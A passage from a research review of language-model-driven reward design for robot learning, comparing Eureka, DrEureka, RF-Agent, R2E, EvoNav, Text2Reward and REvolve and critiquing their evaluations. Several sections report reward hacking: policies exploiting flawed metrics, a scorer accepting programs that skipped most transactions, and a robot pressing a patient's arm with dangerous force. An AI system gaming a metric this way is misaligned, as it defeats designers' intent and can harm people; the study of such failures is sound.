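Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the benchmarks' designers, who were active researchers in the field, and with F itself used as the reward. They report that Eureka outperformed the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks (83 per cent). This figure appears to include ties, because elsewhere they count 24 tasks, all nine from Isaac Gym and 15 from Dexterity, on which Eureka matched or exceeded the experts.

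They also report an average gain of 52 per cent. Because the metrics have different units, they first convert each result to a normalized score:

(F with Eureka's reward − F when training on F) / |F with the experts' reward − F when training on F|

A score of 0 means that Eureka's reward did no better than training on F, and 1 means that it matched the experts' reward, provided that the experts' reward beat training on F. Suppose a humanoid reaches 2 m/s when trained on F, 4 m/s with the experts' reward and 5 m/s with Eureka's. Eureka then scores (5 − 2)/(4 − 2) = 1.5, a gain of 50 per cent over the experts' score of 1.

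The score becomes very large when the experts' reward barely improves on F. If the experts' humanoid had reached only 2.1 m/s, the same Eureka reward would have scored 30. One of Eureka's rewards for opening the cabinet did score 11.98. To limit the effect of such cases, Ma and colleagues restrict each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging. A task at the upper limit still adds about 7 percentage points to the average gain, so a few tasks could account for much of the 52 per cent. The upper limit lowers Eureka's average, and the lower limit raises it if any Eureka reward did worse than training on F.

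In further experiments, two rounds of 16 programs produced better rewards than a single round of 32, so revising a good program helped more than writing extra programs from scratch. When GPT-4 still saw the values of F during training but not those of the reward's components, the average normalized score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6 per cent, with the largest losses on the more complex bodies. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, Eureka still matched or beat the experts on most Isaac Gym tasks.

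Eureka also outperformed Language to Rewards, a system in which a language model fills in a template and then calls ready-made reward terms. Eureka was already ahead after one round, when both systems had tried the same number of rewards. On the two-handed tasks, the ready-made terms resembled parts of the experts' rewards, so Eureka's advantage probably comes partly from its freedom to write new code.

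In Eureka's best-known demonstration, a simulated hand spins a pen. Ma and colleagues used curriculum learning, in which an agent learns an easier task before a harder one. They first used Eureka to find a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and trained a policy on that task. They then continued training the policy, with the same reward, on a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. The final policy spun the pen for many cycles in a row. Neither the policy from the first stage nor one trained on the spin from scratch completed a single cycle, so the reward wasn't enough without the curriculum. The experiment didn't test an expert's reward with the same curriculum, so it doesn't show how much Eureka's reward contributed.

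### Which parts of the comparison favour Eureka

Eureka selects its rewards using F, and these comparisons also use F to measure success. This favours Eureka, because the experts may have wanted things that F doesn't measure, such as less strain on a humanoid's joints. In a separate experiment with human feedback, most viewers preferred a slower humanoid with a steadier gait to the one from Eureka's original search.

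The number of attempts also differed. Eureka could try up to 400 rewards per task. The experts seem to have used trial and error too, since their program for pushing blocks contains many disabled lines, but they didn't record how many versions they tried or whether they judged them by F.

Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, which removes much of the luck from the search. But they reported the best of the five search runs for each task, except when testing the text summary, where they used the average. If they chose the best run by the new policies' scores, some luck remains. In that case, if all five rewards were equally good, the reported result would be too high by about half the standard deviation between training runs. The experts had only one reward per task, so their result is not inflated in this way.

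Scoring each policy by the best of its ten saved versions favors policies whose performance fluctuates during training. If F varied at random from one version to the next, the best of ten would be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, while a steady policy would gain nothing. On the two-handed tasks, performance during training was less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the experts', so this rule probably gives Eureka a small advantage.

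The training settings favour the experts, because the benchmarks' designers had tuned PPO to work well with their own rewards and Ma and colleagues used the same settings for every reward. They suggest that this is why training was less smooth with Eureka's rewards. However, the search had hundreds of chances to find a reward that suited these settings, which partly offsets the disadvantage.

Together, these details make close results uncertain, and therefore also the exact number of tasks on which Eureka won. But they are unlikely to explain a rise in success from 11 to 91 per cent on the kettle task. Eureka was clearly good at finding rewards that raised F under the benchmark's training settings.

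### Why the selected rewards differ from the experts'

Ma and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had reproduced rewards from its training data with only cosmetic changes. For every step of the training runs on Eureka's rewards, they computed both Eureka's reward and the experts' reward, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two, which is 1 for a perfect increasing linear relationship and near 0 when there is no linear relationship. Most of Eureka's rewards for the Isaac Gym tasks correlated only weakly with the experts' and still scored higher. Correlations tended to be lower on harder tasks, and a few were negative.

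Ma and colleagues interpret this as better design. They suggest that experts' rewards are further from optimal on hard tasks, so a different reward has more room to improve on them. They also argue that the negative correlations show that Eureka discovered principles that may run counter to human intuition. In another experiment, which supports part of this view, the search started from an expert's reward and improved on it in every task they tried, whether the original was good or bad. They conclude that people generally know which variables matter but are less skilled at combining them.

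Alternatively, the search may have fitted its rewards to F and to one learner. The two negatively correlated rewards printed in the paper give some support to each interpretation.

One of them, for opening the cabinet, has a correlation of −0.30. It adds exp(20 × drawer opening) to two terms for gripping the handle. The grip terms total at most 2, while the drawer term rises from 1 when the drawer is shut to about 2,400 at the 0.39 metres that F requires. The reward is therefore close to a smooth version of F with a little guidance towards the handle, which is a sensible design.

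The other, for turning an object, has a correlation of −0.26 and a normalized score of 1.45. It looks more like a lucky mistake. The program computes the same number d as before, takes q, the smaller of d and 1 − d, and gives a rotation reward of exp(−0.5 × q). A comment in the code says that this keeps q between 0 and 1, but q is negative whenever d is. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, so the object matches its target both when d is 1 and when d is −1. The rotation reward takes these values:

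| d | Object's position | Rotation reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the target | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | A third of a turn away | 0.78 |
| 0 | Half a turn away | 1.00 |
| −1 | At the target | 1.65 |

The reward is highest at a correct orientation, which may be why training succeeds. But an object half a turn away gets the same reward as one that matches the target with d = 1. This is hard to describe as a design principle, and the program's high score is evidence only that it works with the learner and settings used in the search.

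The correlations can't show which interpretation is right, because they depend on the steps that occurred in training and on the shape of each reward. For example, if a drawer's opening is spread evenly from 0 to 0.39, its correlation with exp(20 × opening) is only 0.76, even though the two always rise together. Some shaping rewards also change the reward at individual steps without changing the best policy. Weak correlations are good evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply copying the experts' rewards, but they don't show that the two sets of rewards favour different behaviour.

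A more direct test would be to train policies on both sets of rewards with other learning algorithms, then score them with other metrics. Ma and colleagues used a single learning algorithm throughout. They also ran Eureka in a second simulator, MuJoCo, where the humanoid reached 7.68 with Eureka's reward and 5.92 with the official one. Because this was a new search, it shows that the method works in another simulator, but not that a reward selected in one simulator also works in the other.

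### Results on real robots

A real robot provides an outside test, because a policy can't rely on faults in the simulator or ignore the limits of the motors. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, used Eureka to train the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, to run forward at 2 m/s. The search still scored policies in simulation, but the final measurements came from a 5-metre track in a laboratory:

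| Reward and training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Eureka with safety instructions | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| Human-designed reward and training | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka, average of 16 versions | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka, best version | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The policy from the original Eureka failed to walk. Ma and colleagues explain that a policy can often score higher in simulation by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally. The search therefore tends to select reward functions without safety terms, such as a penalty for high torque, much as selecting by distance favoured the lurching humanoid.

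To fix this, they kept F unchanged and wrote some of the requirements it left out into the prompt. They told GPT-4 that the policy would run on a real robot, and asked for a steady torso, smooth leg movements and joints that stay away from their limits. The search still ranked rewards by performance in simulation, but GPT-4 had written all of them under these safety instructions. In this experiment, that change alone raised the real robot's speed from 0 to 1.21 m/s.

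DrEureka also varies the simulator's physics during training, a technique called domain randomization. It first tests the policy under different values of friction, mass and other quantities to find where it still succeeds. GPT-4 then chooses ranges within those limits, and DrEureka trains new policies under conditions drawn from them. This raised the average speed from 1.21 to 1.66 m/s. The lead over the human design is less certain than the original Eureka's failure, because the human design's speed had a standard deviation of 0.44 m/s and its policy was trained for a range of speeds. Selection also favors the best version's result, because the researchers chose that version after testing all 16 on the real robot.

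The same method trained the robot to balance on a yoga ball, a task that had no human-designed reward. The robot stayed on for an average of 15 seconds in the laboratory, where it was loosely strapped to a central support. The researchers again added their own knowledge to the prompt, telling GPT-4 to put safety ahead of performance and suggesting a scale for any torque penalty.

Results were mixed for a robot hand that had 20 seconds to rotate a cube as far as possible. DrEureka's policies turned the cube 4.67 radians on average, compared with 3.24 for the human design. However, they held it for only 16.3 seconds on average, while the human design never dropped it. The simulator sometimes reported extreme rotation speeds in this task, so Ma and colleagues put a modest target speed in the prompt to avoid encouraging such extremes.

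## Controlled comparisons of later search methods

Comparing Eureka's rewards with the experts' doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the search rather than from the quality of GPT-4's first drafts or luck. Later studies compare several search methods using the same language model and the same number of candidate rewards for each. They match the number of candidates because training a policy on a reward usually takes far more compute than writing the reward.

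### Searches with longer memories

Whereas Eureka builds on one earlier program at a time, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every candidate in a tree. Each node holds a reward program, its fitness and a summary of its training, and the nodes below it are revisions. To decide which reward to revise next, the search starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves down to the node with the highest value of

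q + λ[√(2 log(N + 1)/n) + v].

Here q is the node's fitness, adjusted towards the best result among its revisions and rescaled from 0 to 1. N counts visits to the node's parent and n counts visits to the node itself, so the square root is larger for nodes visited less often. The term v comes from the language model's estimate of whether the reward could train an expert-level policy. This estimate helps on hard tasks, where the first candidates may all have a fitness near zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so later choices depend mostly on fitness.

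The language model then writes revisions under five kinds of instruction. It may change the reward's structure, adjust its weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards, reason about the chain of revisions so far, or write a reward unlike those in other branches.

On seven Isaac Gym tasks, Gao, Zhang and colleagues gave Eureka and RF-Agent 80 candidates each. They normalize the scores much as Eureka's evaluation did, but without its upper limit. The task of opening a cabinet therefore dominates the average. The experts' reward scored 0.11 there and F alone scored 0.04, so RF-Agent's 0.79 counts as 10.7 times the experts' gain. The right-hand column below leaves that task out:

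| Search and language model | Average, all seven tasks | Average without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o-mini | 1.70 | 1.25 |
| Eureka, GPT-4o | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent, GPT-4o | 2.68 | 1.34 |

Without the cabinet, giving Eureka the stronger language model helped almost as much as replacing its search with the tree. The tree also helped less with the stronger model, which suggests that a good search partly makes up for poor drafts.

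*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the tree with a pool of the five best rewards found so far. The language model writes 16 rewards freely in the first round, and in later rounds it follows one of three prompts. The "Explorer" prompt asks for unusual terms, the "Guardian" prompt for small stabilizing changes to the current best reward, and the "Evolver" prompt for a combination of two rewards from the pool. The Explorer prompt produces 12 of the 16 candidates in the second round and none in the fifth, when the other two prompts produce eight each.

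When every method used the language model Qwen3-Max and 80 candidates, the average normalized scores on six tasks were 1.46 for Eureka, 2.15 for RF-Agent and 2.49 for R2E. Without the cabinet task, the averages were 1.13, 1.26 and 1.36. The order stays the same, but R2E's lead over Eureka falls from 1.03 to 0.23.

Chang and colleagues also varied the size of the search, which helps to separate first drafts from revision:

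| R2E search | Candidates | Running "ant" | Turning an object in one hand | Two-handed pen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round of 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.6 | 0.39 |
| Five rounds of 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 0.60 |
| Three rounds of 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 0.65 |
| Five rounds of 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.4 | 0.90 |

The best of 16 first-draft reward functions beat the experts' score of 11.4 for turning an object but fell short of their 6.33 for the ant. Five rounds of four candidates did better than one round of 16 on all three tasks. That is only four more candidates in total, so revision itself seems to help. Testing 80 independent first drafts would show how much revision helps at the full budget.

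### Luck in the comparisons

In both studies, the reported spread comes from training five policies on the final reward. It therefore includes variation from training but not from the search, which may be larger. In the RF-Agent tests with GPT-4o, Eureka scored 12.27 on one object-turning task, above the experts' 8.56. In the R2E tests with Qwen3-Max, it scored 4.93 on the same task, below the experts' 6.94.

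Another R2E result supports the same conclusion. When Chang and colleagues enlarged the pool from five rewards to 16, the complete search scored 3.84 on the ant task, less than the 4.83 they got from a single round of first drafts. A search that keeps its best candidate can't end with a lower recorded score than it had after its first round, so the gap must come from different first drafts or from different results when they retrained the winner.

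Methods with similar budgets can also differ in how many times they restart the search. In *MLREF*, the new method runs three complete searches of 27 candidates each and keeps the best result. Its total of 81 candidates is close to the 80 given to RF-Agent, but a method with three starts is less likely to suffer from one bad start, so part of any advantage may come from the restarts.

*Beyond Scripted Search* gives the search the longest memory. An agent with file and search tools can read the code, score and training curves of every earlier candidate before it writes the next batch. This addresses a weakness of tree search. In logged runs on seven two-handed tasks, 77 per cent of 684 candidates neither improved on the best reward nor appeared in a later prompt. At an equal budget, the agent's rewards raised success on ten such tasks by 29.9 per cent over the average of the competing methods;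 the margin over the best of them would be smaller. The agent can't run the evaluation or alter its records, but the task specification includes the evaluation metric, F, so the agent can write rewards that target F directly, including its faults.

Studies that introduce a search method usually find that it wins. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilt published methods in shared code and compared six of them with the same amount of policy training. REvolve, which keeps a population of rewards and recombines them, did best on three of four groups of tasks, and no other method consistently beat the rest. Of 30 individual design choices, only four clearly helped:

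- keeping the saved policy that scored highest on its own reward
- summarizing the training feedback
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of the search

The paper then added five simple choices to an existing method and tuned the combination on four tasks. A version that ranked candidates by the benchmark's own reward came first across all 21 tasks. The paper also found that later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most revisions adjusted the weights of existing terms.

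### Screening candidates before full training

Another way to save training runs is to reject weak rewards without training on them fully. Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, search for rewards that teach a robot to cross a crowd, using three stages:

1. A script takes 100 recorded scenarios, each with ten possible robot paths. At each moment it ranks the paths by a fixed rule that puts success first, then progress, then collisions. It ranks them again by the candidate's total reward and computes the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. Eight candidates evolve for ten generations on this score.
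2. The search trains a small policy on each candidate for 8,000 steps, and the language model revises the reward after seeing measurements such as success rate and travel time. This happens 16 times.
3. The search trains full policies for 10 million steps each, in three rounds of eight.

All 128 small policies together take about a million steps, a tenth of what one full policy needs. These are the results in a crowd whose members sometimes change their destinations:

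| Reward | Reached goal (%) | Collided (%) | Time intruding on people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 89.4 | 7.9 | 4.2 |
| Eureka | 86.7 | 10.0 | 7.3 |
| CARD | 91.4 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| EvoNav | 93.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 |

CARD, an earlier method, screens rewards by checking whether they rank successful recorded runs above failed ones. Zhao and colleagues estimate that EvoNav's search cost $4.81 and CARD's $18.02. They give no cost for Eureka, so the table compares Eureka with EvoNav under the same policy design and training, but not at a matched search budget.

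Most of the improvement in success rate came before full training. The first-stage reward gave a success rate of 90.1 per cent, and the second-stage reward gave 92.9 per cent. Full training raised the success rate only a little more, but it cut the collision rate from 5.9 to 4.5 per cent.

Low-compute screening adds a second metric, which can be wrong independently of F. F can still reject a bad reward that passes the screen, so only a training run is wasted, but a good reward that fails the screen is lost because F never scores it. Selecting on the correlation for ten generations also favours rewards that happen to suit the recorded paths. If none of those paths goes in circles, the correlation can't show that a reward encourages circling. Short training instead favours rewards that policies learn from quickly, as short lifetimes did in Fish-or-Bait.

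EvoNav depends on candidates keeping roughly the same ranking from one stage to the next. As evidence, Zhao and colleagues show that performance distributions look alike across stages. This doesn't establish that the rankings are similar, because two stages could have identical distributions even if the best candidates in one were the worst in the other.

The screening rule omits the measure in the table's last column, which is how much time the robot spends in places where people are about to walk. The robot trained on EvoNav's reward spends almost twice as much time there as the one trained on the hand-written reward. The simulated people avoid one another but don't react to the robot, so it can cut across their paths with little consequence unless it hits someone. In the later stages, however, the language model was given these intrusion figures, and it ranked the final candidates using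 all the measurements. A designer who cared more about people's comfort might have chosen a different reward.

### A narrower space of rewards

Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, reduced the need for search by asking the language model for less. It writes a short function that measures progress on one or more parts of a task, such as how close the hands are to a cup's handles and how far the cup has turned. Fixed rules divide these measurements into bins. The agent then receives

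task reward + λ/√c,

where the task reward is the sparse reward for success, c counts visits to the current bin and λ is a small constant. The bonus encourages the agent to reach levels of progress it has rarely reached before.

With four candidates per task, this method averaged 59 per cent success on 20 two-handed tasks, 4 per cent better than Eureka with 80 candidates per task. Using the progress measurements directly as a dense reward gave 45 per cent, and counting visits to bins defined without knowledge of the task gave 34 per cent. Those two figures come from single runs, whereas the 59 per cent is an average of five runs.

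The visit counts probably make mistakes in the progress function less harmful, because the agent doesn't have to maximize that function. Much of the gain also depends on human design choices. Without the researchers' functions for measuring distance and rotation, the language model included an irrelevant speed, and success at catching an object fell from 76 per cent to zero. When the researchers let the language model choose the bins, success at swinging a cup fell from 97 per cent to zero.

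A search with fewer candidates can also train each one for longer. On a task that requires catching two objects, every method scored near zero at first. Sarukkai and colleagues then trained four policies for 2 billion steps each, which in total equals the training in 80 ordinary runs. The best policy succeeded 55 per cent of the time.

The narrower space also brings R closer to F. A bonus of λ/√c shrinks as the visit count c grows, so the reward approaches the task reward. The selected reward can't fit the quirks of one learner as closely, but the policy trains directly on the success measure and can learn to exploit any fault in it.

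### How first drafts fail

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines what went wrong with individual rewards. Most of its tests use small grid worlds with sparse rewards, PPO as the learning algorithm and the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. Two faults recurred in first drafts of the rewards.

One fault, which the paper calls reward flooding, occurs when the agent repeatedly collects small rewards without finishing the task. In DoorKey-8×8, an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding about 5 per cent of the time. The other fault is a misread interface. For example, the program may use the wrong numbers for actions or request information the environment doesn't provide. A rarer problem is a bonus too small to guide the agent.

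To fix such faults, the method trains a policy for 500 episodes and applies simple rules. If the average reward exceeds 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20 per cent of the time, the prompt warns of possible reward hacking. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the added reward may be too weak. The language model can revise its program up to three times before the full training run of 3,000 episodes. Average success over ten runs was:

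| Task | No added reward (%) | First draft (%) | After revision (%) | Hand-written reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |

The gains were large on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, but on LavaGap the agent did best without any added reward. The extra training used for testing drafts doesn't explain the DoorKey result, because a first draft given the same total of 4,500 episodes still averaged 57.9 per cent.

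However, the revision prompts also described common mistakes, and the first-draft prompt did not. When the language model received only the success rate and average reward, its revised programs scored 68.6 per cent on DoorKey and 11.5 per cent on KeyCorridor. When it also received the general list of mistakes, but no diagnosis of its own program, the revised programs scored 87.6 and 70.7 per cent. The list therefore seems to account for much of the improvement.

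A stricter comparison gave the first draft the same list and a complete description of the interface. Both conditions then started from the same program, with ten pairs of runs in each row:

| Language model and task | Informed first draft (%) | After revision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, DoorKey | 79.2 | 94.6 |
| Haiku 4.5, KeyCorridor | 52.1 | 46.5 |
| Opus 5, DoorKey | 91.1 | 99.9 |
| Opus 5, KeyCorridor | 84.2 | 99.9 |
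| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DoorKey | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, KeyCorridor | 62.7 | 77.9 |

None of the six differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This is weak evidence that revision has no effect, because the tests had little power. In the most promising comparison, Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four pairs improved and six tied. Four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so even this comparison could not have reached significance. The table gives clearer evidence about first drafts. A better prompt raised Haiku's DoorKey result from 58.3 to 79.2 per cent, and DeepSeek's first drafts left almost no room for improvement. With the full interface description, every program also passed the checks for misread actions and missing information.

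The diagnostic rules can mislead the search. In two locomotion tasks, the environment never recorded a success, so a high reward triggered the warning about reward hacking every time. The language model removed useful reward terms in response.

### Separating the draft from the training run

The paper also measures how much results depend on which reward the language model writes and how much on luck in training. For four tasks, it takes five rewards and five random seeds and trains all 25 combinations. It then splits the variance of the scores. The estimate for rewards is

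(mean square between rewards − residual mean square)/5,

with negative values set to zero. The subtraction removes the differences between reward averages that chance alone would produce. A matching calculation gives the part due to training seeds. The rest includes unexplained noise and cases where a reward happens to suit one seed.

| Task | Reward written (%) | Training seed (%) | Remainder (%) |
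|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96 | 0 | 4 |
| KeyCorridor | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Reacher, moving an arm to a target | 19 | 23 | 57 |
| Hopper, a one-legged runner | 7 | 30 | 63 |

The 95 per cent interval for the reward's share is 66 to 100 per cent on DoorKey and 0 to 90 per cent on KeyCorridor, so only the DoorKey result is fairly secure. If the estimates are roughly right, a single training run is enough to tell a good DoorKey reward from a bad one, but on Hopper a search that trains once per candidate would mostly select lucky runs. Extra training also improved the Hopper return more than revising the reward did. Raising the number of episodes from 1,000 to 1,600 with the same reward increased the return from 453 to 882, while revising the reward with the same total number of episodes reached only 525.

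When success depends mostly on the initial draft, writing several drafts may work as well as revising one. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested this by writing three rewards independently, training briefly on each, and then training fully on the best. This method scored 92.3 per cent on DoorKey, close to the 93 per cent chance that at least one of three drafts works if each works 58 per cent of the time. On KeyCorridor, selection scored 60.1 per cent and revision 86.7 per cent, but with ten runs each, the difference could be due to chance.

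Another control used a small population. The language model wrote two rewards, the search kept the better one, and the model wrote two revisions of it. This took the same four calls and 4,500 episodes as revision with diagnosis. It scored 98.4 per cent on DoorKey, against 94.6 for diagnosis, and 61.7 per cent on KeyCorridor, against 46.5. Neither difference was statistically clear, so the diagnostic method had no demonstrated advantage over a simple search.

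The KeyCorridor figure of 86.7 per cent may also have been high by chance. Smaller reruns of the standard method, with three or five runs each, averaged between 35 and 71 per cent.

### Independent sampling at equal cost

Studies of program search in other fields compare evolution with the simplest alternative, asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tested this method and a second one in which each batch of programs builds on earlier programs that ran. At equal budgets, at least one of the two matched or beat the purpose-built evolutionary system in every setting.

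Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, argue that comparing search methods by the number of programs they generate favours evolution. Evolution's prompts include earlier programs, so each new program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes), compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. When both approaches were given the same number of tokens, sampling got about six times as many attempts as evolution. Evolution's lead was then 5 per cent or less in 12 of 15 combinations of task and method, including one where it did slightly worse than sampling. In the other three, all on a geometry problem about placing points, its lead was 23 to 28 per cent.

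None of the five tasks involved reward design. Two were geometry problems and three were computing problems, such as scheduling transactions, and a program can score solutions to all of them without training a policy. Reward design does require that training, and in EvoNav's estimates it accounted for all of the $4.81 except the 21 cents spent on the language model. Testing six times as many rewards would take about six times as much training, so the saving in tokens would hardly matter. It is therefore more relevant to compare the methods at equal numbers of candidates, and there evolution's advantage was still 6 per cent or less on every task except the geometry problem about points.

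*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to reward design and finds a large benefit from evolution. Its language model writes the reward and chooses what the agent observes. On two grid tasks, evolution reached 97 and 76 per cent success, while 30 independent samples averaged 2.1 and 0.8 per cent. On two robot tasks, evolution reached 55 and 67 per cent, while the samples averaged 21.5 and 10.9 per cent. Even the best of the 30 samples fell far short of evolution on every task, so the gap isn't only the result of comparing an average with a selected winner. The reward and the observations have to work together, which probably makes a good first draft much rarer than it is on DoorKey.

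### What a higher score leaves open

Comparing searches at equal budgets can show which one raises a given F most efficiently with a particular language model and learner. Because the comparison uses F to rank the searches, it can't test whether F measures what the designer wants.

Oved and colleagues showed how much this can distort a ranking. In the transaction-scheduling task, one evolutionary method scored five times as high as independent sampling, but its best program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the scorer accepted it. When they counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the advantage fell to 2 per cent. Selection had also favoured programs that left transactions out, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all did so.

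*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found similar faults in robot benchmarks. On simulated walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained policies earned at least 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and two of the paper's authors judged all nine unnatural. The team also scripted policies that hopped while facing backwards or rocked in place, to check that the fault lay in the benchmark. These policies earned comparable rewards. In another task, a robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

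## Studies in which people or models judge the trained agents

Researchers noticed those unnatural walkers by watching them, because the problem did not show in their scores. In some search methods, a person or a model compares the trained policies or comments on them as part of the outer loop, and these methods rely less on the fitness metric F or do not use it.

### A slower runner that viewers preferred

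Ma and colleagues also used a person's written comments to teach Eureka's simulated humanoid to run, because F may not match what people want and open-ended tasks may have no F at all. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and nobody selected among candidates. GPT-4 revised the reward using the person's comments instead of the automatic summary of training.

One early humanoid ran with what the person called a "duck walk", alternating its legs but keeping its torso very low. GPT-4 doubled the bonus for an upright torso, added a bonus for height and penalized a low torso. The next humanoid hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added penalties for uneven use of the legs and for fast rotation, but dropped both new height terms. The person asked for the low-torso penalty back, and GPT-4 restored it in the fifth reward.

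That last request was about the program, so whoever wrote it had looked at more than the video. The program has another fault that the video couldn't have revealed. Its penalty for uneven use of the legs is the distance between 1 and the sum of two joint readings, which doesn't measure how much work each leg does. Judging only the gait, like using a fitness score, leaves the reward program unchecked.

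Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students who had not worked on the project two videos in random order, one of the humanoid trained with comments and one of the best humanoid from Eureka's original search. "A large majority" preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran a bit slower. If viewers had no preference, a split of 15 to 5 or wider would occur about 4 per cent of the time. Most viewers therefore ranked the two policies in the opposite order to F, the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues use to define a hackable metric.

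All 20 votes concern the same two videos, so they are evidence about two policies more than about two methods. The viewers also chose the humanoid they preferred, whereas the original search optimized for running speed. The search succeeded at this, but speed did not capture everything the viewers cared about. *Hacking Reinforcement Learning with a Little Help from Humans (and LLMs)* describes the experiment as small and preliminary and notes that it covers a single scenario.

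People can also judge agents less accurately than a formula. In an experiment in *The Role of Human-in-the-Loop Preferences in Reward Function Learning for Humanoid Tasks*, a volunteer watched videos of six humanoids and compared how fast they ran. The volunteer chose one with a task score of 4.520 over another with 5.937. Both looked fast, but a formula would have easily told them apart.

### Text2Reward

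Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *TEXT2REWARD*, built a system that never uses a fitness metric to choose a reward. It works as follows:

1. A user states the goal in a sentence, such as "push the chair to the marked position". An expert supplies a compact description of the environment, written as Python classes that list the robot, the objects and their measurements.
2. GPT-4 writes one reward program. In some runs, the prompt includes an expert's reward for a similar task as an example.
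3. A script runs the program and returns any error message to GPT-4, which repairs the code. This cut the error rate from 10 per cent to almost zero.
4. A learning algorithm trains a policy on the reward.
5. The user watches videos of the policy and asks for changes in plain language. GPT-4 rewrites the reward, and the process returns to step 3.

The automatic repair in step 3 only ensures that the program runs. Only the user in step 5 can catch a program that rewards the wrong behaviour.

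Xie and colleagues first tested the rewards without any human comments. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, policies trained on these rewards matched or beat those trained on experts' rewards, in both success rate and learning speed. They measured success with the benchmarks' own metrics. No search had used those metrics to select rewards, so selection can't have inflated the results, as it could have in Eureka's evaluation. They had also tuned the learning algorithms to suit the experts' rewards.

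Some of the gains came from rewards that required less of the robot. In a door-opening task, one generated reward left out the experts' final stage, in which the robot steadies the door. That made the task easier to learn, and the reward outperformed the experts'. In another task, the generated rewards let the robot turn a tap by pushing it with one side of its gripper. The success rates don't measure whether a designer would accept these shortcuts.

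Six other behaviours, including flips by a one-legged robot, had no expert reward to compare with. Xie and colleagues watched 100 attempts at each and counted between 94 and 100 as successes. One of the six was lying down, which they judged the four-legged "ant" to have done successfully 98 times.

Later, an ant given the same instruction, to lie down, did so the wrong way up. The user replied that its torso should be "top down, not bottom up", and the next policy complied. The original instruction hadn't mentioned orientation, so GPT-4's output was consistent with it. A judge who checks only whether the ant is lying down would pass both policies, and a metric based on that instruction probably would too.

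Comments helped less when the first draft was poor. In a task where a robot had to stack one cube on another, two rounds of comments raised success from zero to almost 100 per cent when GPT-4 had started with an expert's example. The gains were smaller without the example. Xie and colleagues wrote the comments themselves, based only on what an ordinary user would see.

### REvolve

In Text2Reward, each comment is about a single policy. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) has people compare policies and uses their votes to guide a search over many reward functions. The three tasks are driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run and opening a door with a robot hand.

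GPT-4 writes 16 rewards per generation for seven generations. It changes one component of an earlier reward or combines components from two. The search divides the rewards into 13 groups and keeps a new reward if it scores at least as well as its group's average. Unlike Eureka, the search therefore keeps rewards that are good but not the best.

Ten people judge each generation, and each of them watches 20 pairs of clips lasting 30 to 40 seconds. They choose the better clip or declare a tie, and tick boxes to show what they liked and what needs work. GPT-4 receives the ticked items as text. The votes become fitness scores through the Elo system, which chess players use for ratings. If policies A and B have ratings a and b, the expected result for A is

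E = 1/(1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

After the vote, A's rating changes by 32 × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Every policy starts at 1,500. When two policies with that rating meet, the winner gains 16 points. A policy rated 1,600 gains only 11.5 points if it beats one rated 1,500, and drops 20.5 if it loses. The full search collects 1,400 votes on 112 policies, so each policy appears in about 25 votes.

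Hazra and colleagues also ran REvolve with a handwritten formula for F, and ran Eureka both ways. New evaluators, who had taken no part in the searches, then compared the best policies:

| Source of the policy | Driving | Humanoid | Hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1,586 | – | – |
| REvolve with human judges | 1,575 | 1,586 | 1,594 |
| REvolve with a formula | 1,529 | 1,514 | 1,524 |
| Eureka with human judges | 1,499 | 1,557 | 1,522 |
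| Eureka with a formula | 1,411 | 1,434 | 1,443 |
| Expert's reward | 1,397 | 1,407 | 1,415 |

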